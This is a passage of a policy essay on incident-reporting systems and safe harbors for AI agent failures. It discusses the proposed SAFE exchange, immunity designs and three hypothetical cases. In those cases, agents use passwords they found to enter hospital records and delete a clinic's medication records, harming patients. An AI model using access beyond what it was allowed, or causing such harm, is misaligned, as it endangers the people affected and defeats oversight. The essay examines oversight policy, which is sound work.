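The technology industry is planning a reporting system with no legal protection for those who report. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents involving AI agents. Members would report incidents and some near misses within four business days and preserve records of what the agent did, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as an example and promises confidential reports and a focus on learning. But SAFE has no formal safe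 harbor, a rule that shields those who meet set conditions from liability. A regulator or an injured customer could still try to obtain a member's report.

Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", which suggests that some companies will share information without immunity. But the companies had so far seen only a draft, and it is easier for a company to support a reporting system than to report its own failures to it.

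Soriano's colleague Justin Boitano compared an agent's logs to a flight recorder and said that SAFE followed NASA's model. This mixes up two institutions, because NTSB investigators study flight recorders, while NASA collects people's own accounts of what went wrong. The logs may show that an agent used a password it should not have had, but a manager may have to explain why the agent had it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbor for companies that look for their own violations. A company that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it could get a reduced penalty or immunity, with exclusions for bad faith and some serious cases. This addresses the concern that companies will avoid looking for problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy works in much the same way, but companies used it mainly to disclose minor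 violations, and a safe harbor for AI companies may have the same problem.

Some other safe harbors would protect outsiders who test AI systems. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* proposes protecting researchers who look for flaws in a company's models, as long as they follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (2026), on reporting AI flaws, draws on legal work that describes such protection as vital to security research. Protecting researchers is easier to justify than giving a developer immunity, because the researchers did not create the flaw. It could also make immunity for developers less risky, since the researchers' reports would give regulators evidence from outside the company.

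*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that an approach like the EU's aviation regulation could support the reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act. The regulation shows that legislators can combine a duty to report with protection from punishment. But it mainly protects individuals, whereas Article 73 binds providers, so it doesn't show that the combination would work for AI companies. The paper also recommends replacing written accounts with broad categories to protect privacy, which would make reports safer to file but less useful. For example, an airline that learned only that a pilot had made an "autopilot error" would not discover that its own checklist had made the mistake more likely.

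Other proposals focus on who should collect the reports. Shaffer Shane, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the UK government to start with the most urgent gap in reporting and perhaps eventually collect reports from all UK regulators. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for Congress to set up an incident reporting system to detect dangers before they cause widespread harm. Dixon and Frase would combine mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, because voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents.

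Limits on use matter more when reports go to a central collector, because a single report could reach many enforcers. For cyberattacks alone, Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Moran's bill deals with this by applying its limits to every agency that receives the information.

### Four designs and three cases

Suppose a law requires developers to report incidents within seven days. It sets a fine of up to $10 million for skipping a required safety test, and a separate fine of up to $10 million for a late or knowingly false report. Three developers each skip the test, which would have shown that their AI agents misuse old passwords.

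- **The near miss:** An agent logs in to a hospital's records with a password it found, but a power cut disconnects it before it changes anything. The hospital notices nothing. The developer reports the event two days later.
- **The late report:** An agent deletes a clinic's medication records, and two patients become seriously ill after taking the wrong doses. The developer knows the cause within a day but reports it six weeks later, when the clinic threatens to sue.
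- **The false report:** An agent does the same damage at another clinic. The developer reports on time, but its managers write that the agent passed the test, although they know that nobody ran it.

The law could treat these reports in four ways. It could offer no protection. It could cut the fine for the skipped test by 75 percent if the report is timely and honest. It could give the reports use immunity, which still lets officials follow leads from them. Or it could send all reports to a confidential channel run by a public research body without enforcement powers. That body would give the developer a dated receipt and normally keep the developer's name from the regulator.

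| Design | Near miss, reported in two days | Harm, reported after six weeks | Knowingly false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Up to $10 million, with the report as evidence | Up to $20 million, with the report as evidence | Up to $20 million and possible prosecution |
| Reduced penalties | Up to $2.5 million | Up to $20 million, with no discount | Up to $20 million and possible prosecution, with no discount |
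| Use immunity for timely reports | Up to $10 million if other evidence, such as the agent's logs, proves the violation | Up to $20 million, with the report as evidence because it was late | Up to $20 million and possible prosecution, because the immunity does not cover lies |
| Confidential channel | Nothing, unless the regulator learns of the event elsewhere | Up to $20 million if the clinic tells the regulator and other evidence proves the violations | Up to $20 million and possible prosecution, if the research body refers the report or someone else exposes the lie |

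For the near miss, use immunity is little better than no protection, because the regulator can learn from the report which logs to demand. Derivative-use immunity would amount to complete immunity, since nobody had any other reason to investigate. That seems reasonable in exchange for learning about a danger the hospital itself had missed, but it would be harder to defend if the developer had knowingly skipped the test.

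Once the seven days have passed, no design gives the developer whose agent deleted the first clinic's records a strong reason to report. It can wait and hope that the clinic blames its own staff. Legislators could offer a smaller discount for late reports, perhaps 50 percent in the first month, or increase the penalty for lateness each day, as Moran's bill does. They could also deny the discount to a developer that reports only after the clinic has threatened to sue.

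A deliberately false report gets no protection under any design, but someone still has to discover the lie. This is hardest with the confidential channel, because a body without enforcement powers may be unable to demand the test records. Developers should lose protection only for statements they knew were false, since engineers can easily misunderstand a failure in the first few days. Wei and Heim suggest letting companies amend early reports once they have investigated.

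The law also has to specify who decides whether a developer has lost its protection. If the law offers no protection, the developer can only challenge the fine in court. The regulator can reasonably decide on discounts if the developer can appeal, because the regulator already sets the fine. A judge should decide on use immunity, because officials who want to use a report have an interest in deciding that they can. The research body would decide when to pass on a developer's name, on grounds listed in the law, such as evidence of a lie or a crime. A court would then decide whether the developer had lied.

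Under every design, the regulator should be able to make a developer suspend the agent, cancel its passwords, run the missing test and warn the hospital or clinic. This is straightforward if the regulator receives the report. The research body could only give warnings and advice, and it would struggle to hide who had filed the report. NASA can warn an airport about a confusing runway without revealing which pilot complained, but a warning about a well-known AI model identifies its developer. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier would contain only about five companies.

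The law could let the body name the model and describe the defect to the regulator's engineers. The engineers could order repairs but could not pass the information to colleagues who impose fines. They would also have to check that the developer had made the repairs, which the FAA failed to do at Southwest. Even if a developer were completely immune from fines, the threat of a long suspension would give it a reason to stay silent.
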